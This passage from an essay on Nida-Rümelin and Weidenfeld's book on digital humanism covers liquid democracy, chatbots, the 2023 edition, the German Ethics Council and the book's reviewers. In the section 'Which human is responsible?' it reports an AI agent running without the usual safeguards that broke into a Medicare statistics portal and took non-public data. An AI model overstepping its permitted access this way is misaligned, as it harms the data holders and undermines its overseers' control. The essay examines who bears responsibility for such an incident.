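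On democracy, their main target is "liquid democracy", in which citizens do not leave decisions to parliament but vote online on each issue or delegate their vote to someone else. They object with theorems about voting, the simplest of which is Condorcet's paradox from 1785. Three equally large groups rank three proposals:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
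| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Z | X | Y |
| C | Y | Z | X |

One majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. If the chair puts X against Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If she starts with Y against Z, Y wins and then loses to X. She can therefore decide the winner by setting the order of the votes.

The paradox also affects parliaments. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld answer that a governing coalition usually reduces the choice to two options, but an online vote on a single yes-or-no question does the same. They argue more convincingly that politicians can be held accountable. A politician who speaks for a bill and then votes against it has to explain herself, and nobody could demand an explanation from millions of online voters. They also mention the German district of Friesland, which introduced liquid democracy in 2012 and dropped it four years later because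 too few people used it.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld oppose an unconditional basic income. They argue that it would require very high taxes and divide society into people with jobs and people who had left working life for good. They also doubt that digitalisation will reduce the total number of jobs. That happens only if productivity, or output per hour worked, grows faster than total output. If productivity doubled in ten years and output grew by half, the economy would need a quarter less labour. In that case, they would use the freed time for shorter working hours, sabbaticals and further training. The arithmetic is right, but their optimism is based on the weak productivity growth of the years before 2018, and they concede that this could change.

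### Talking to software

Most of the concrete rules in the book come from a dispute with an insurance company. An employee entered the wrong type of policy, and for weeks the company's software produced a contract, debits, reminders and legal threats, although everyone involved agreed that it was a mistake. This stopped only when the customer reached a person. The company later admitted that no human had made any of these decisions.

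Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld make four demands based on such cases. Companies should label letters and e-mails written by software, and tell customers whether they are dealing with a person or a program. Everyone should have a right to speak to a human. Legislators should redefine product responsibility so that companies cannot leave customers to deal with faults in their products.

In the chapter on chatbots, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld follow the philosopher Paul Grice in holding that words have meaning only if a speaker intends something by them. Chatbots intend nothing, so they only appear to communicate. But the authors also say that a "Bathing prohibited" sign has meaning because an authority put it up. By the same reasoning, an insurer's chatbot could speak for the insurer, and the insurer should be bound by what the chatbot tells customers. In 2017 Weidenfeld could recognize chatbots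 within minutes because they kept changing the subject. Current ones can stay on topic for hours, which strengthens the case for labeling them.

### Which human is responsible?

All these demands assume that a human is responsible for what software does. A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify that person. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. On 19 June it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

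OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, almost a month later, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message a day and a half after that.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would have to say that the agent did not act, because it had no reasons of its own. OpenAI therefore could not shift the blame to it. But nobody at OpenAI had decided to break into the portal either, so the break-in has no author in their sense. The case differs from that of the self-driving car, whose manufacturer chooses in advance how it will behave in a crash.

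They could look instead for the human decisions around the break-in. Someone let an agent without the usual safeguards reach the open internet, and someone decided how closely to monitor it. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, stresses that although the software did something its creators had not intended, OpenAI was responsible for telling the government once it knew.

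Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI's rival Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open question. Tucker (2026) writes in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts expect criminal cases to be very difficult, partly because there is no evidence that companies designed their models to hack into other networks. Tucker also quotes Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, who compares the developers to a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked. The owner did not intend the attack but knew it could happen.

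The comparison fits Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's view, since a tiger is not a moral agent and its owner is. But it implies that people are responsible for what they should have foreseen as well as for what they decided. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do not say how far such responsibility extends, or how a company should divide it among the engineer who set the task, the manager who approved the test and the executives who set the monitoring budget. They do want companies to use digital technology to assign responsibility clearly. For AI agents, that could mean naming, before each run, a person who can stop the agent and must report any harm it does.

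## The 2023 edition after ChatGPT and its reviewers

Piper released Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's paperback on 28 September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. The paperback appears as an altered new edition of the 2018 book in the reading list at the end of a 2023 interview with Nida-Rümelin and his colleague Klaus Staudacher.

The 2018 title named a position, digital humanism, and the subtitle promised an ethics for the age of AI. The new title is a question about what AI can do and what it may do, the two halves of the 2018 argument, and digital humanism has moved to the subtitle. The subtitle now also includes ChatGPT and the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds where people meet as digital figures. The metaverse became a fashionable topic in 2021, when the company Facebook renamed itself Meta. It fit easily into the book, which already had a chapter on virtual worlds in 2018.

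Changes to the text are harder to establish. The library catalogue does not list the paperback's chapters. The paperback has 271 pages, but they are smaller than those of the 2018 edition, so the page count does not show how much is new. Both editions are illustrated, which suggests that the paperback keeps at least some of the film scenes. The chapter on chatbots probably needed the most revision, since it was about much weaker programs.

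The best evidence of what Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld added to the 2023 edition comes from outside the book. Nida-Rümelin talked about ChatGPT in the 2023 interview and later cited the new edition in an article that discusses ChatGPT. The book may differ from what he says in them.

### ChatGPT as a "plagiarism machine"

The interview appeared on the website of bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation that Nida-Rümelin helps direct. He grants that ChatGPT has impressed everyone, but calls it "a plagiarism machine" that understands nothing and only pulls information from sources. He used the phrase again the following May in London Speaker Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024).

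Nida-Rümelin gave a fuller version in an article for the newspaper *Die Welt*, written with Dorothea Winter of the Humanistische Hochschule Berlin. The title translates as "AI can write like Shakespeare, but it only copies". According to bidt's summary, they argue that chatbots pick up phrases that occur in certain contexts and reproduce them in sentences that are mostly correct but to which the chatbots attach no meaning. The argument is the same as in the Chinese room, with a real program in place of the woman and her manual.

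The claim about understanding may be right, but the claim about copying is mostly wrong. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the language model behind ChatGPT until it is good at predicting how a text continues. The model then writes by making one such prediction after another, without a library of texts to copy from. It can copy a passage that occurred often in its training data, but most of its longer answers match no source. Nida-Rümelin and Winter mention that ChatGPT can write operating instructions in the style of Shakespeare. Shakespeare left none, so the model must have combined what it had learned about his style and about manuals. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show this even more clearly, since nobody had written them before.

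The phrase "plagiarism machine" also fits badly with digital humanism. To plagiarise is to pass off someone else's work as one's own, and a machine without intentions cannot do that. Nida-Rümelin could reply that he is speaking metaphorically. Staudacher says in the interview that it is harmless to say a spam filter "decided" an e-mail was spam, as long as everyone remembers that people set the criteria beforehand by programming or training the filter. If "plagiarism machine" is a metaphor of this kind, the charge is that companies used other people's texts without credit. That is a serious complaint, but it has no bearing on whether the program understands anything.

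Nida-Rümelin and Winter's two practical objections are stronger. First, ChatGPT gives one answer without alternatives or context, so even experienced users may take it for the only relevant one. Second, any prejudices in the training data reappear in its answers. The first objection is somewhat dated, because newer chatbots often search the web and link to what they find, but a user who wants a second opinion usually still has to ask for it. Nida-Rümelin and Winter still consider chatbots useful in education and in complex decisions where someone needs a quick overview, provided that users check the information and companies are more open about their data.

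Staudacher is more cautious about the future than the phrase "plagiarism machine" suggests. He warns against crediting AI with abilities it does not have, "at least not today". He also says that no machine will relieve people of weighing reasons, at least as long as AI is based on algorithms. He thus leaves open the possibility of a different kind of machine, as the 2018 book did.

### Animism and mechanism after ChatGPT

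In his article for bidt from about May 2024, Nida-Rümelin cites the 2023 edition for the observation that people treat ChatGPT as if it understood their questions, knew a great deal about the world and gave them advice in a benevolent and cooperative spirit. He cites the 2022 English edition for the charge of animism, which therefore predates ChatGPT. The 2023 edition seems to have extended the charge to chatbots.

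The observation combines several attitudes that can occur separately. A user may think that ChatGPT contains a lot of knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, without supposing that it wishes her well. She may type "please" out of habit. She becomes an animist only if she believes there is a mind behind the answers. Nida-Rümelin's other example is the Australian science agency CSIRO, which wants to "make technology empathetic". If the engineers only mean software that recognises an angry caller and transfers him to a human, their word is misleading, but they are not attributing a soul to the software.

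In the interview, Nida-Rümelin compares people's reactions to humanlike robots with the ancient belief that lightning was a punishment from Zeus. But ChatGPT, unlike lightning, answers questions, so someone who thinks it understands her can cite its relevant replies as evidence. Nida-Rümelin needs an argument, such as the Chinese room, to show that this evidence is misleading.

The other half of the article warns that people may then come to see themselves as machines too. Even if treating machines as agents does not lead people to see themselves as machines, both errors remove human responsibility. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice. If the chatbot is an agent, the bank can blame it, and if the managers are only machines themselves, there is nobody to blame. This explains why Nida-Rümelin sees a threat to democracy and law, which both depend on people who answer for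 what they do.

The bidt project page on digital humanism rejects the "e-person", a legal status that would make machines accountable for the damage they cause, on the grounds that even complex AI systems lack the necessary degree of reason, freedom and autonomy. This is a good reason not to blame a machine morally, but the law already treats companies as persons although they have no minds. A legislator could create e-persons with compulsory insurance just to ensure that victims are compensated. The better objection is that manufacturers might use the status to escape liability.

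### The German Ethics Council

On 20 March 2023, half a year before the paperback, the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) published a long opinion on AI at the request of the president of the German parliament. The council's press release (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023) lists Nida-Rümelin as deputy spokesman of the working group responsible for the opinion. His influence is easy to see in the English summary, *Humans and Machines* (German Ethics Council, 2023), which connects reason, freedom and responsibility through the idea of authorship and uses the Chinese room and the felt quality of experience to argue against functionalism. The opinion therefore does not give the book independent support, but it differs from the book in several useful ways.

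Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld had followed Freud in attributing the belief in machine minds to childish fantasies. The council instead blames theories, above all behaviourism and functionalism, which lead people to infer thought from performance. The council's argument is fairer, because a functionalist can defend her theory but can do little to answer the suggestion that her belief is childish. The council also uses the word "mechanistic" for two errors, seeing people as machines and seeing machines as animate. Nida-Rümelin kept these errors apart at the press conference and described a "double front" against them.

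The council also argues differently for the limits of simulation. In its summary, it argues from the dependence of human reason on having a body and living among other people, not from Gödel's theorem, and concludes that nobody can simulate thinking as such. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion goes too far. People may need bodies to learn what pain or hunger is, but they have written about both at length, and a model can learn from their texts how a person with such experiences would reason. It might miss things that nobody has written down, but how much it would miss is an empirical question, and pointing out that humans have bodies does not settle it.

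In the council's unusual reading of the Chinese room, the person who knows Chinese is whoever wrote the instructions, not the woman in the room or a computer. This fits Searle's story, in which somebody had to write the manual, but not ChatGPT, because nobody wrote its rules for answering in Chinese. They emerged in training, which engineers who know no Chinese could have run. The council itself notes that even experts with full access to the code cannot completely understand the strategies that such systems derive.

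The council's chair, Alena Buyx, was firmer in public than the council was in writing. In *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, Buyx (2023) asks whether a machine could ever have intelligence equal to a human's and whether future machines could act with full intention, and her short answer is no. In its summary, the council says only that existing systems lack understanding and intentions, and calls it "questionable" whether complex machines could ever reason as people do. It rules out treating machines as persons at present and for the foreseeable future.

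The opinion is most helpful on responsibility, where the 2018 book had left a gap. The council asks five questions: who is responsible, to whom, before which authority, for what, and under which norm. If an insurer's chatbot misstates a policy, the insurer might be responsible to the customer, before a court, for the false information, under contract law. The council adds that people can be negligent about results they did not intend but could have foreseen.

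It also describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's result more readily than a person's. A doctor may accept a program's diagnosis without checking it, even if she doesn't believe that the program has a mind, and the program gradually takes over a decision that is officially hers. If so, persuading people to give up animism would not be enough to protect human responsibility. Hospitals would also have to change how they present results to doctors, as the council recommends.

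The council's general standard is that AI should expand human authorship and not diminish it. It wants every relevant patient group to have access to medical AI that careful studies have shown to be superior, but warns that doctors could lose skills by relying on it. It acknowledges that therapy apps may reach people who would otherwise get help too late, but worries about the apps' quality and about patients becoming attached to them. Nida-Rümelin told the press that software could replace teachers for vocabulary or arithmetic practice, as long as the personal relationship between teacher and pupil does not suffer. He added that ChatGPT forces schools to ask what knowledge and skills pupils need.

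### The reviews

The published reviews concern the earlier editions. There seems to be no review of the 2023 paperback, which is common for a paperback reissue.

The German Catholic journal *Communio* printed a three-page review, *Was ist digitaler Humanismus?*, in its first issue of 2019. The library record lists neither the reviewer nor the book, but the title, date and subject headings fit the 2018 edition.

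Tan Meng Yoe (2023), of Monash University Malaysia, reviewed the English edition in *Religion and Social Communication*. Tan likes the use of films because they are accessible and capture how a culture feels about AI at a given time. Tan also accepts most of what Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude from them, including that the robots in Spielberg's *A.I.* are more likely a comment on racism than a serious view of robots. Tan's main criticism is that the book attacks "Silicon Valley ideology" in general terms and would benefit from specific examples and case studies. Tan excuses this omission as outside the book's scope, which is too generous, since the book presents digital humanism as the alternative to this ideology.

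Viktorya Melkonyan and Narine Mkrtchyan (2025) reviewed the English edition in a political science journal of Yerevan State University. They praise its novelty and raise no objections, but much of their review seems to describe a different work. They credit the book with a study of international law on digital security, including maritime and humanitarian law, and with the thesis that a new branch of international law is forming. International law does not appear in any of the chapter titles, and the reviewers do not mention the films. The review is therefore poor evidence of how readers received the book.

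The most substantial response may be the introduction to *Humanismo digital*, a Spanish translation that the Universidad Pedagógica Nacional in Bogotá published in 2026. Teachers and doctoral students translated the English edition and added comments to most chapters. The project began in a seminar in November 2022. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld wrote nothing new for it, and their preface comes from the English edition.

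In the introduction, the editors Rocío Rueda Ortiz and Claudia Rozo Sandoval share the concern about a technological utopia but also raise the question of power, writing about multinational companies that turn social life into platforms for profit and about algorithms that reproduce discrimination. They also ask what becomes of the knowledge of Indigenous, rural and Afro-descendant communities, which official culture has long dismissed. Nida-Rümelin partly answers them in his bidt article, where he bases humanism on the Socratic assumption that people can think for themselves regardless of origin, gender or schooling. He also finds humanist traditions in Confucianism and Buddhism. Digital humanism still needs more economics here, as it does on Tan's point, because this answer doesn't cover who should own the platforms.

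In a blog post, the British sociologist Mark Carrigan criticises a textbook chapter by Nida-Rümelin and Winter that covers some of the same ground as the book. He complains that they do not separate cultural humanism, roughly an ideal of how people should live, from ontological humanism, a claim about what kind of being a person is. Carrigan largely shares the usual criticisms of the cultural ideal but thinks that critics of technology need the ontological claim. He worries that a purely cultural digital humanism would be little more than transhumanism under a new name, though he admits that he has only skimmed the literature. The worry does not apply to the book, which bases its ideal of authorship on the claim that human beings can deliberate and machines cannot. But the distinction is still useful, because a reader who doubts that claim could accept the ideal.

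### Nida-Rümelin's statements in 2025 and 2026

Nida-Rümelin has continued to defend digital humanism, with more practical advice for users. On 3 April 2025 he discussed AI with the systems engineer Jasvin Bhasin on the Bavarian radio station Bayern 2. bidt's *Julian Nida-Rümelin in Bayern 2 discussion on dealing with digital transformation* (2025) quotes his suggestion of playing language models off against each other to get a hint of what is right and wrong. He adds that their output is not the world's collective knowledge.

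This is sensible advice, within limits. If two models each gave wrong answers to 10% of questions and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1%. But models learn from many of the same texts, so they may share a mistake. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though disagreement is still a good reason to check further. The advice also fits Nida-Rümelin's view of machines as tools, since the user has to weigh the answers herself.

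In March 2026 Nida-Rümelin appeared at a conference in Munich on how Europe can hold its own in digital competition, according to bidt's *SZ Digitalgipfel 2026* (2026). In the preface to the English edition, he and Weidenfeld had already contrasted the market-driven American model of digitalisation with state control in China and hoped for a more humane third way, which they saw emerging in the European Union.

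The undated announcement of a keynote lecture by Nida-Rümelin gives a somewhat different account of Silicon Valley ideology from the 2018 book, which traced it to the Puritans. The announcement describes the ideology as a merger of libertarian belief in the pure global market with Nietzsche's vision of the superhuman. It still concludes that only humans bear responsibility.

In these statements, Nida-Rümelin does not withdraw any claim from 2018. He made all the dated statements before AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, so they do not show whether he would still call such systems plagiarism machines.
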